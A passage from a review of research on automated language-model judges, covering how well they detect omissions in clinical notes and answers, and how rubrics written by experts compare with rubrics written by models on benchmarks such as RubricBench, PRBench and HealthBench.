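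Aftahee and colleagues compare only averages, so their results don't show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lawyers found fault with the same answers. They also planned to have the lawyers rate whether each answer was safe to rely on, but report no results for this. For someone acting on free legal advice, that rating would matter more than clarity or conciseness.

The fire-safety benchmark relies less on legal experts than its subject suggests. Officials at the National Fire Agency answered its 876 real questions and cited the relevant statutes. Chae and colleagues, who work at a graduate school of data science, then matched those citations to provisions in their collection. A model generated the other 3,395 questions, and the researchers checked whether the provisions supplied were enough to answer them. An automated judge that agreed with the researchers on those questions would match careful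 readers of the statutes, but a practising lawyer might still disagree about whether the provisions are enough.

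## Experiments with planted omissions: can a judge see what is missing?

Nothing in a text marks an omission, so a checker can notice one only by expecting the missing content. That expectation may come from a source document, such as the transcript of the consultation that a note summarises, or from professional knowledge.

In a planted-error experiment, researchers remove or change something in a sound text and see whether the checker notices. Because they know what they removed or changed, the test doesn't depend on experts agreeing about what is there. By contrast, when clinicians and lawyers graded the same answers as automated judges, nobody knew in advance what each answer lacked.

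### Missing lines in poems and code

The simplest version of this test requires no professional knowledge. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave language models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub. Scores used F1, which penalises both failing to list a removed line and listing a line that was not removed. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, averaged 71.2%. No model scored above 40.0% on the code changes.

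Finding insertions was much easier than finding omissions. When the researchers added lines from *Harry Potter* to the poems instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5%. One of them, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 32.8% at finding missing lines in poems.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model looks up relevant parts of its input. The model can look up an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves no position to look up. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had removed something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on code changes rose from 35.7% to 64.9%. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker would help any reader by showing where to look.

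These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do. Fu and colleagues also point out that a short program could solve the task, so a model able to run code could get full marks without reading the poem. They warn that even a perfect score would not show that a model can handle omissions in general. Their task gives the model the complete original, whereas a judge checking a clinical note has to work out which parts of the consultation belonged in the note.

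### Building notes with a known gap

That harder task has become common because of AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) cite three audits of AI-written notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. To test whether automated judges can detect omissions, they built 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a complete note and a copy with one planted error.

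The experiments started with transcripts of consultations, some scripted and some between clinicians and actors playing patients. Two of the collections included notes written by clinicians, but these notes were not complete enough to serve as the versions with nothing missing. A model audited all 98 notes against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in each, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. More than half of the discrepancies in the first collection were missing facts. The audit was stricter than ordinary practice, since a concise note can reasonably leave things out, but it suggests that clinicians' notes are a poor standard for judging completeness.

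The researchers therefore had a language model list the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and used other model calls to audit the list. On consultations whose facts people had already written down, the method recovered 646 of 650. They then repaired each note until it matched its list, and deleted a given fact everywhere the note stated it.

Deleting a fact completely was difficult because the complete notes stated 32% of their facts more than once. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, a panel of models from two families accepted only 71 of 126 attempts. In most of the rejected attempts, some form of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. The researchers also deliberately made partial removals. The 293 omissions in the main test consisted of 150 complete removals, 86 that left a fragment of the fact and 57 that left a full restatement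 elsewhere in the note. For comparison, 202 commissions added something false or altered something true.

### What the judges missed

Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, all using the same model from OpenAI's GPT family. The designs differed in three ways: whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note or also that nothing important was missing, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the result came from one answer or eight combined.

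Their first measure, paired discrimination, is

(share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower) + ½ × (share of ties),

so a judge that guesses gets 0.5. The best design scored the note with an omission lower in 43% of pairs and tied in 41%, which gives about 0.63. In the remaining 16%, it preferred the note with the omission. This measure is generous to the judge, because in practice no complete copy exists for comparison. The second measure covers single notes: how often a judge flags a note with an omission, and how often it flags a complete one.

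| What the judge checked, and how | Paired, commissions | Paired, omissions | Omission notes flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only, yes or no, eight times | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only, score, once | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only, score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
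| Support and completeness, yes or no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The scores often quoted for judges are 0.79 to 0.94 on commissions and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The low end of the omission range is slightly unfair, because the judge that scored 0.500 had not been asked to look for omissions. But the four designs that had been asked scored only 0.539 to 0.634, and none of them flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete ones. Even for facts that had been removed entirely, the best design's paired score was 0.690.

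Fox and colleagues follow one critical examination finding through the test. The transcript and the complete note each contain it twice. One flawed copy of the note omits both mentions. The other omits the finding from the examination section, which now reads as normal, but still cites it in the doctor's impression. A judge that gives one overall verdict on the whole note passed all three versions. A second method, which checks the note fact by fact, identified the missing finding in the first flawed copy. A physician who didn't know which method had flagged what agreed that the note lacked it. No method flagged the second copy.

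Other omissions that the best of the eight designs missed included an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin and a positive Murphy's sign, which is pain on pressing below the right ribs that suggests an inflamed gallbladder. A language model can easily recognise that these facts are important when it sees them.

### Why rewording and voting did little

The researchers' employer already used a judge that was instructed not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction didn't improve the paired score on omissions, which went from 0.518 to 0.505. Adding an explicit instruction to report significant omissions raised the score to 0.556, and the judge flagged 25.6% of the notes with omissions, up from 13.1%. False alarms stayed at 12.1%. This was the only rewording that caught more omissions with no measured downside, and the judge still missed three-quarters of them.

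Asking eight times instead of once added at most 0.05 to the paired score.

The researchers also used GEPA, a program in which a language model reads a judge's mistakes and rewrites the judge's prompt. Applied to the best of the eight designs, it raised the paired score on unseen notes by only 0.004. This result is weaker evidence against rewriting prompts than it seems, because every prompt GEPA tried had to run without reasoning and with answers limited to 1,024 tokens, or word fragments. In an earlier run, the winning prompt told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one, but the judge had no room to do that.

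Some changes to a prompt make a judge flag more texts without making it better at telling good texts from bad. In a test on physician-labelled clinical texts where all the errors were of commission, not omission, adding a request to check completeness raised detection from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9%.

DeLucia and colleagues found much the same with answers to patients' questions, where there is no transcript to check against and judges must rely on medical knowledge to decide what an answer should include. Their three judges scored answers for completeness in several formats, from a three-point scale to a checklist. On 540 answers in which clinicians had marked the omissions, AUC was between 0.49 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. On a second set, drawn from HealthBench, it was between 0.50 and 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers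 using these scores, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

Worked examples from clinicians raised F1 for detecting incomplete answers, which DeLucia and colleagues attribute to the judges flagging more answers overall. Their figures mostly support this, but not for every judge. With the three-point scale on HealthBench, GPT-5 Mini's F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.67 while its AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58. Llama 3.3 70B's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63, so the examples did improve its ability to distinguish incomplete answers from complete ones.

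The HealthBench result is also the weaker of the two. The researchers had GPT-4.1 check the answers against the clinicians' criteria and called an answer incomplete if it met fewer than three-quarters of them. Since physicians' own answers met only about a third of the criteria in *ClinConsensus*, failing such a threshold doesn't mean an answer is unsafe. The 540 answers are a better test because clinicians rated how much harm each omission could do.

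### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues had more success when they replaced the question "is anything missing?" with a series of questions about whether particular facts were present. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
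3. The judge looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The judge flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. Each flag includes the missing fact, so a doctor can check it in seconds.

The last step matters because an average over all the facts, like the score from a typical rubric, barely changes when one fact in 38 is missing. Complete notes contained 95.3% of their facts, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. On a smaller set of notes, a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts and with the same rate of false alarms.

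The researchers also retested the prompt that GEPA had written, this time letting the judge reason before scoring. In a single call, the judge listed the facts, checked them and gave a score out of 10, and any score below 10 counted as a flag. By majority vote over three runs, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. It costs about a tenth as much per note as the pipeline ($0.046 against $0.45), but the doctor receives only a score and has to find the problem without help.

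At these rates, if 150 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the single call would flag about 55 of them and 53 of the complete notes, so roughly half of its warnings would be false. The pipeline would flag about 37 notes with omissions and 23 complete ones, so both methods would miss most of the omissions.

Both methods nearly always miss an omission when the note states the missing fact elsewhere. The single call flagged 4 of these 57 notes and the pipeline flagged none. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection, the surviving mention was under a different heading. A doctor who reads only the examination section would conclude that the examination was normal. One could still argue that nothing was lost, because the note mentions the finding. Whether the omission counts as an error depends on a domain norm about where findings should appear, and searching the whole note for the fact doesn't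 apply that norm.

The pipeline is also worse at catching commissions. Its paired score on them was 0.661, below all eight ordinary designs, because adding an invented fact doesn't remove a real one. A developer who used it would need a second judge to look for false statements. The single call doesn't have this problem and scored 0.978. Neither method can detect a fact that its own list leaves out, just as a judge with a rubric can't be relied on to detect a missing criterion.

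### Reasoning, other models and real notes

Fox and colleagues ran the eight designs without reasoning to match the cost and speed limits of real products. They later gave several judges a reasoning budget on a smaller set of 131 omissions and changed nothing else.

| Judge | Paired, omissions, no reasoning | Paired, omissions, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Support and completeness, score, once | 0.570 | 0.670 |
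| The same, with the pipeline's fact list in the prompt | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| A detailed prompt written by hand, with eight examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| GEPA's prompt, which lists the facts first | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline without severity grades | 0.786 | not tested |

Reasoning helped, but a judge with reasoning and the list still did worse than the pipeline. From the figures in the first column, the researchers attribute about a third of the pipeline's advantage to having the list and the rest to requiring a separate verdict on each fact. LEGIT's judges, who had to decide each legal issue separately, had a similar advantage over GPT-4o, which marked a Polish exam paper as a whole.

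With the same reasoning budget, the plain prompt scored 0.670 in the table and GEPA's prompt scored 0.669, even though the plain prompt doesn't mention listing facts. This weakens another of the researchers' arguments, that the single call is independent evidence that listing the facts is what works. The improvement in the single call may come mostly from reasoning. The researchers didn't test whether the plain prompt with reasoning would also flag single notes well.

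A different model changed the single-note results considerably. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the plain completeness prompt and minimal reasoning, flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and 2% of the complete ones. When the researchers counted any score below 10 as a flag, as they had for GEPA's prompt, it caught 44.9% of the notes with omissions in one ordinary call. Its false alarm rate was 9.6%, within the 10% limit they set for a usable judge. They caution that this cut-off works only because Gemini 3.1 Pro gave most complete notes exactly 10, which may not hold for notes from other sources. The cut-off for GEPA's prompt has the same weakness. The conclusion that ordinary judges can't detect omissions in single notes therefore applies to the GPT model they tested more than to judges in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro still did worse on omissions than on commissions, with paired scores of 0.683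 and 0.961.

One objection to the pipeline's results is that the pipeline resembles the method used to build the benchmark, since both start by listing the facts in a transcript. Fox and colleagues answer that a deliberately crude fact-checking method with its own prompts had a similar paired score, 0.801. A better answer is their test on 261 real notes by three commercial scribes. A panel of models had confirmed an omission in 87 of the notes and found no errors in the other 174.

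The single call flagged 85.1% of the notes with omissions and 44.2% of the others, while the pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with omissions and 22.4% of the others. Some of these false alarms may be omissions that the panel missed, because real notes leave out more than one fact. With a stricter threshold, the single call flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of the others. Of the 45 notes with omissions that the pipeline flagged, 34 had a flag that appeared to name the same fact as the panel. The method finds real gaps, but a developer would have to reset the threshold for each product.

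The researchers designed the pipeline themselves and work at Composo, a company that builds commercial evaluation tools. The physician who checked their results is also a co-author. On ten notes where the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, this physician sided with the pipeline every time, without knowing which verdict came from which system. The researchers have released the benchmark, prompts and judges' verdicts, so others can check the main results without relying on that physician.

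### Whether experts notice more

Fox and colleagues didn't have doctors review the same notes, so their experiment can't show whether an expert would do better. The closest evidence they cite is from Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. The physicians who reviewed the drafts caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and they caught omissions about as often as other errors.

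Experts and judges therefore seem to fail in different ways. The physicians missed most errors of both kinds, whereas the judges caught most commissions but missed most omissions. If that pattern holds, a developer who replaces physicians with an ordinary judge would catch many more false statements but perhaps no more omissions, and could easily mistake the overall improvement for progress on both kinds of error.

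The physicians' detection rate is similar to that of the two repaired methods, but this is only a loose comparison because the tasks differ and the physicians didn't have the source document. Fox and colleagues also cite higher detection rates for people. Clinicians who could read the source alongside a summary found about half of its omissions. Twelve radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of words missing from reports, but that task is easier because the gap is often visible in the sentence itself.

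Automated judges don't always show this asymmetry either. Hussain and colleagues found the opposite pattern in responses from mental health chatbots, which Fox and colleagues attribute to a different task and measure.

### Noticing a gap and knowing that it matters

Any short summary omits most of its source, so noticing an omission is useful only to someone who can tell whether it matters. The pipeline's low false-alarm rate depends on flagging only missing critical facts. When Fox and colleagues let it flag missing supporting facts too, it caught 59.0% of the omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the complete notes.

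DeLucia and colleagues found that worked examples helped judges notice omissions but not weigh their importance. They looked at answers that clinicians had called incomplete but a judge had passed. With the three-point scale, the judge's explanation showed no awareness of the clinician's concern in 77.0% of these cases. Worked examples reduced that to 49.9%, but the share in which the judge mentioned the gap and dismissed it as minor grew by 27.3 percentage points. The judges also made the opposite mistake, failing answers that clinicians had accepted, usually over a gap the clinicians considered inessential. GPT-5 Mini sorted the explanations, so the exact shares are uncertain.

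Experts often disagree about importance too. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) separates judging importance from checking for omissions in summaries of hospital stays. Its system first predicts which sentences in a patient's record belong in the summary, then has a language model check whether the summary covers the 100 most important ones. Two board-certified clinicians reviewed the system's top ten suggested omissions for each of 25 model-written summaries.

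| Clinicians' verdict on the suggestion | *OmitEHR* | Language model ranks importance |
|---|---|---|
| Both called it a meaningful omission | 71 | 17 |
| Only one did | 70 | 66 |
| Neither did | 109 | 167 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.43 | 0.18 |

The clinicians disagreed on almost as many of *OmitEHR*'s suggestions as they jointly confirmed. Of the 179 suggestions that at least one clinician rejected, 82% were rejected as clinically unimportant and 37% as already covered by the summary. In a separate exercise, two clinicians judged whether a summary reflected the content of particular sentences, and their kappa was 0.65. The two agreement figures come from different items and slightly different versions of kappa, but they suggest that experts agree more about what a text contains than about what it should contain.

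Experts can also change their minds about which facts are important. The physician working with Fox and colleagues graded ten missing facts that the pipeline had rated critical, and at first agreed about only one. After reading the model's reasons, the physician agreed about six and considered all ten worth recording. One was that a patient had been coughing a lot for two days. This looked trivial alone, but together with the findings in the patient's calf it suggested a blood clot in the lung. The first grades may have been hasty, because the physician graded 24 facts in under eight minutes, and the persuasiveness of the model's reasons may have influenced the later ones.

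Such disagreement limits what any test of completeness can show. Researchers who remove a fact from a text know that it is missing, but not whether a doctor would want it there.

*OmitEHR* can capture some of this judgment without anyone having to write it down. Lin and colleagues trained it on 3,500 hospital stays, using clinicians' summaries as a record of what they thought worth including. The last column of the table shows the results when GPT-5-mini ranked the sentences by importance instead. At least one clinician confirmed 56% of *OmitEHR*'s suggestions, compared with 33% of GPT-5-mini's, and the gap was wider for suggestions that both clinicians confirmed.

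The size of that advantage is uncertain. The clinicians saw explanations written by a language model beside each suggestion, and no one mixed in false suggestions to test how readily the clinicians would approve them. On 300 sentences that clinicians had labelled directly, GPT-5-mini ranked importance at least as well as *OmitEHR* (AUC of 0.86 against 0.82, a difference that could be due to chance). *OmitEHR* is also trained on past summaries, so if clinicians at one hospital routinely leave out a warning they should include, it will learn that the warning is unimportant.

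## Rubrics written by experts and rubrics written by models

Grading with a rubric means deciding what a good answer must contain, then checking whether a particular answer contains it. When an expert writes the rubric, an automated judge can do the checking. Increasingly, a language model does both, writing a rubric from the question and grading the answers against it.

Writing a rubric takes different knowledge from applying one. A judge checking whether a legal memo gives the filing deadline only has to find a date. The writer who adds that item to the rubric has to know that the deadline exists and that missing it would end the case. LEGIT's judges agreed well with lawyers when they had a list of issues, but that list came from a court.

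### Changing only the author of the rubric

Researchers can separate writing the rubric from applying it by keeping the judge and the answers fixed and changing only who writes the rubric. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *RubricBench* with 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets, in which people had already marked the better answer. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each question without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their versions. Most of the rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria.

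Each judge picked the better answer under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the question alone, and with the human rubric. The scores below show how often its choice matched the human label, where guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Human rubric | Its own rubric | Gap between the rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 82.9% | 54.6% | 28.3 |
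| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 84.7% | 56.4% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 85.3% | 58.0% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 84.9% | 57.8% | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 73.4% | 46.7% | 26.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 84.2% | 59.3% | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 82.5% | 60.4% | 22.1 |

The last column is the rubric gap, the accuracy a judge gains when a human-written rubric replaces one written by a model. The gap is between 22 and 28 points for all seven judges. GPT-5.1 did little better than chance with its own rubric and got 82.9% right with the human one. It did the checking both times, so its checking ability can't explain the difference.

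On a random sample of 100 pairs, Zhang and colleagues also changed who did the checking.

| Who checked | Human rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Replacing Gemini's rubric with the human one added about 30 points, whether Gemini or a person did the checking. Replacing Gemini with a person as the checker added only 7 to 9 points, and with 100 pairs some of that could be chance. The researchers don't report how well people did without a rubric, so we can't tell from the 61% whether Gemini's rubric misled them or just failed to help.

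More computing power didn't narrow the gap. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many it sampled, and repeatedly refining its rubric made almost no difference. But with two criteria picked at random from the human rubric, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4%. A newer model doesn't seem to have solved the problem. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 scored 60.3% on the same pairs with its own rubrics.

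Zhang and colleagues also used a language model to compare the generated criteria with the human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. The most successful, CheckEval, starts from general criteria that people wrote. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics. The researchers call these hallucinations, but some may be sensible points that the annotators didn't think of. Others may be broader versions of human criteria, because two criteria counted as a match only if essentially the same answers would satisfy both.

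Unlike the accuracy figures, these percentages also have no human baseline. Two annotators wrote each rubric separately, but the researchers don't report how many of one annotator's criteria the other also wrote. If two careful people share only 60% of their criteria, a model that recovers 54% is doing almost as well as a person.

### A request that no one can meet

In one example, a user asks for Java code that converts SQL queries into MongoDB queries and wants it "to handle all the cases". SQL is the standard language for databases organised in tables. MongoDB stores documents and has its own way of querying them, so a converter that handles every case is unrealistic.

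The human rubric requires an answer to point out the problem with the user's request for "all the cases", state which queries its code supports, and implement those. The generated rubric requires the code to handle "all the cases" and to use a particular software library and design pattern that the user never mentioned.

One answer claims to handle everything but uses text-matching rules that convert only some queries. The other explains that full conversion isn't feasible and offers code for a defined subset. The human rubric favours the second answer and the generated rubric favours the first. The judge that used the generated rubric applied it correctly, since the second answer doesn't handle all the cases. But the rubric left out the fact that full conversion isn't feasible, which an experienced programmer would have noticed before reading either answer.

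The model that wrote the rubric may have had this information too. In the published prompt for one of their main generation methods, Zhang and colleagues ask for a checklist to test whether an answer "strictly and accurately follows all directives". That instruction could lead a model to list "handles all cases".

*Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the prompt can affect a rubric written by a model. One question asked for an analysis of every company listed on the NASDAQ. An ordinary prompt produced a rubric that required an answer to list all the companies. When the researchers prompted a model to write criteria in five roles, including a user and a domain expert, the combined rubric required the answer to acknowledge that the request was impractical.

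The prompt may also explain some of the results on safety, where the rubric gap was widest. Gemini 3 Flash judged only 25.3% of the safety pairs correctly with the strict prompt, far worse than guessing, and 91.3% with the human rubrics. When a user asked for something harmful, a generated rubric could reward the answer that complied. The models probably knew that an assistant should refuse such requests, since that norm is widely known. But two other generation methods scored 28.8% on the same pairs, so the wording of one prompt is unlikely to be the whole cause.

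Another example is less clearly a failure. A user writes "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the missing information and not to calculate with a guessed rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic under an assumed rate. A financial adviser might reasonably do both, using 3% as an illustration and then asking for the real rate. HealthBench's physicians disagreed most often about conversations where the user had left out relevant facts. Experts may also disagree about whether to use an assumed rate here, but the score treats the human rubric's position as correct because the person who labelled the pair preferred it too.

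### Errors that remain with a human rubric

The best judge chose wrongly on about 15% of pairs when given the human rubrics. Some of these errors come from the rubrics or the labels, since people using the same rubrics were wrong on 8% of the sample, and others come from the judge.

In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a function in a program. The judge noted that one answer supplied only a fragment, but chose it because it explained the problem better. In another, the judge counted how many criteria each answer met, although some criteria mattered more than others. RubricBench's criteria have no weights. A rubric that marked which criteria were required and set a fixed rule for adding up the results could prevent both errors.

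A fixed rule wouldn't help when the rubric doesn't distinguish between the answers. On a question about hydration, both answers met every criterion, and the judge picked one because it fitted "healthy hydration practices" slightly better. Pan and colleagues found that judges similarly added values they hadn't been given.

The judge also did poorly when neither answer was acceptable. In a second pair for the SQL request, one answer attempted the conversion, but its code wouldn't compile. The other compiled but converted nothing, because it left the conversion logic as comments. The judge chose the one that compiled, though a programmer would probably have rejected both.

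### How far the rubric gap applies to experts

Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose hard pairs. They kept a pair if the question had several requirements, if automated judges had made at least two reasoning errors on it, or if the worse answer looked better, meaning it was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident. This selection lowers the judges' scores, which is why DeepSeek-V3.2 could do worse than guessing when it had no rubric. The 27-point gap was therefore measured on difficult, misleading cases and is weak evidence about the average question.

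On three benchmarks that weren't selected in this way, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% with no rubric and 78.5% with its own rubrics. Its rubrics may have lowered its accuracy because a short list displaced other things it would have considered. Even a perfect human rubric could add only 13 points to the score without a rubric. On ordinary questions, a developer who has no human rubrics may get better results with no rubric than with the model's own.

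The annotators also limit what RubricBench can show about professional knowledge. The nine annotators were a mix of practitioners in the relevant areas and doctoral candidates in computer science or related fields. None is described as a clinician or lawyer, and more than a third of the pairs are general chat. Their training probably mattered most in coding, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 59.0% with its own rubrics and 88.2% with the human ones. That 29-point gap is only slightly larger than its overall gap of 27, so much of the advantage may come from reading a request carefully, which doesn't require professional knowledge.

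### Rubrics from lawyers, financiers and physicians

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria written by 182 legal and finance professionals. The legal contributors had law degrees, and the finance contributors had a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years of experience. The professionals based the tasks on questions from their own work or from their clients.

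Each expert then wrote 10 to 30 criteria for the task. They rated each criterion on a six-level scale from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", then gave it a weight between −10 and 10. Negative weights let experts penalise things that an outsider might mistake for thoroughness. In one example, an answer loses points for discussing a section of the US tax code that doesn't apply.

A second expert reviewed and edited the work. An independent expert then marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", and the agreement rate was 93.9%. This suggests that few of the criteria are wrong, but it can't show how many are missing, because the independent expert judged only the criteria already on the list.

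Akyürek and colleagues also compared how two experts and several automated judges graded answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.589. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.605 with the two experts, and o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged 0.603. Given a professional's rubric, these two models therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But 0.589 is only moderate agreement for criteria that most readers were supposed to apply in the same way.

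Expert rubrics also vary in quality. ProfBench, a smaller benchmark that includes finance, consulting, physics and chemistry, has 2,448 criteria for 80 tasks. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) left ProfBench's chemistry tasks out of their experiments because they found vague or hedged criteria and inconsistent demands for numerical precision. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) describes another finance benchmark whose expert rubrics list many facts that the question doesn't ask for. Some may be facts any analyst would know to include, and others may just be what the rubric's writer had in mind. A model that leaves out either kind will look less expert.

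*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) prompted Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, to act as a physician and write a rubric for each of 300 conversations from HealthBench, whose criteria were written by physicians. The model missed 56.4% of the physicians' criteria, and 55.7% of its own criteria matched none of theirs. These rates depend heavily on how similar two criteria must be to count as a match. Under a looser threshold, only 8.7% of the model's criteria were unmatched, so most of those that failed the stricter threshold were probably on relevant topics but less specific than the physicians' criteria.

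In one conversation, a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric and the model's rubric both reward an answer that tells her to arrange a transfer and lists the danger signs. The physicians' rubric also covers what to do while waiting, such as raising her hips and not pushing the cord back if the umbilical cord comes out first. It deducts 10 points for recommending manoeuvres to free the baby's shoulders, because a woman in labour can't perform them on herself. The model's rubric has no equivalent to this deduction, which requires picturing who will read the answer and where.

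But the physicians' rubric contradicts itself. It awards 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour and deducts 10 for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. Hisada and colleagues found a similar contradiction elsewhere in HealthBench.

A simpler fault in the model's rubric is that it gives negative points to five good behaviours, such as "Does not downplay the urgency of complications". If the rubric were applied literally, an answer that met every criterion would gain 17 points and lose 17. Physicians' own answers averaged −0.035 under this model's rubrics, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics. Some of that difference may come from reversed signs rather than missing medical knowledge. A stronger model or a simple check could correct the signs.

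Dhole and Agichtein got better results by showing physicians' rubrics for 20 similar conversations to the model. It then missed 41.2% of the criteria, and the rank correlation between scores from its rubrics and scores from the physicians' rose from 0.426 to 0.545. In the labour example, the new rubric mentioned care during the wait for transport. It also rewarded advice to have a birth plan, which is of little use to someone already in labour.

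### How much of the gap newer methods close

The strongest result on RubricBench comes from Sun and colleagues, whose method learns criteria from people's votes. A language model looks at pairs of answers and proposes criteria that would separate the preferred answer from the rejected one. The method collects these criteria in a bank of about 1,000. For each new question, it selects six and adds up

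relevance to the question × learned weight × the judge's verdict

for each of them. The verdict is positive when the criterion favours answer A and negative when it favours B, so A wins if the total is above zero.

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this method scored 82.8%. The same judge scored 59.0% with its own rubrics and 83.1% with human-written ones, so the method closed 23.8 points of the 24.1-point gap. It still lagged on safety, at 83.8% against 92.5%.

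The method still depends on human judgment, because it learned from about 36,600 comparisons in HelpSteer3, whose preference labels come from human annotators. When the researchers kept the selected criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%, so most of the advantage comes from the weights, which the method had inferred from those labels. HelpSteer3 also supplied some of RubricBench's pairs. Sun and colleagues removed training examples whose wording overlapped with the tests, but the method may still have learned the tastes of the annotators who labelled both.

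Other methods use no human labels. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model agent tries to write an answer that meets every criterion in a rubric but has a serious defect. If a second agent confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle repeats up to seven times. On nine sets of answer pairs, average accuracy rose from 70.1% with directly generated rubrics to 77.1%. When the attacker only described possible defects and didn't write the bad answers, accuracy was 71.7%.

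Writing a bad answer that passes a rubric is a practical way to look for what the rubric lacks, and it might also help human rubric authors. But it works only if an agent can detect the defect. If a claim has a filing deadline and none of the agents has that information, none will flag a memo that omits the deadline.

The five-role method of Fu and colleagues also improved on rubrics from a single prompt. With GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 74.8% on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult answer pairs. Across five models and three benchmarks, the method beat the best alternative by 3.1 to 16.4 points.

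The main results for Rubric Armor and the five-role method include no human rubrics for comparison, so the share of the gap they close is unknown. There is indirect evidence from Rubricon, which also uses no preference labels and seems to leave most of the gap open. In Rubricon, GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics, and the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's is kept. Missing criteria are then added and misleading ones removed. On RubricBench, the result agreed with the human label 59.8% of the time, even though only pairs whose scores clearly differed were counted, which would normally make the task easier. However, the setup differs from that of Zhang and colleagues, and human rubrics don't always reach 83% either. *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) reports 75.1% for a judge with human rubrics on 230 of the RubricBench pairs.

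Tkachenko and colleagues also compared their generated rubrics with rubrics written by professionals. For each task, they ranked eight models' answers under both kinds of rubric. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.516 on PRBench, 0.424 on ProfBench and 0.388 on HealthBench. For PRBench, the generator had also received an expert's step-by-step reasoning, and for HealthBench it had received physicians' sample answers. The researchers recommend that experts always review and improve generated rubrics.

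These correlations look low, but they are hard to judge without the usual baseline of how closely experts agree with each other. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) notes that researchers usually compare generated rubrics with expert ones by the similarity of the criteria or by the scores they produce. Both approaches treat one expert rubric as the right answer. If two lawyers separately wrote rubrics for the same task, the resulting rankings might also correlate at only 0.6, in which case Rubricon would agree with a lawyer about as well as a second lawyer would.

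### What writing a rubric removes

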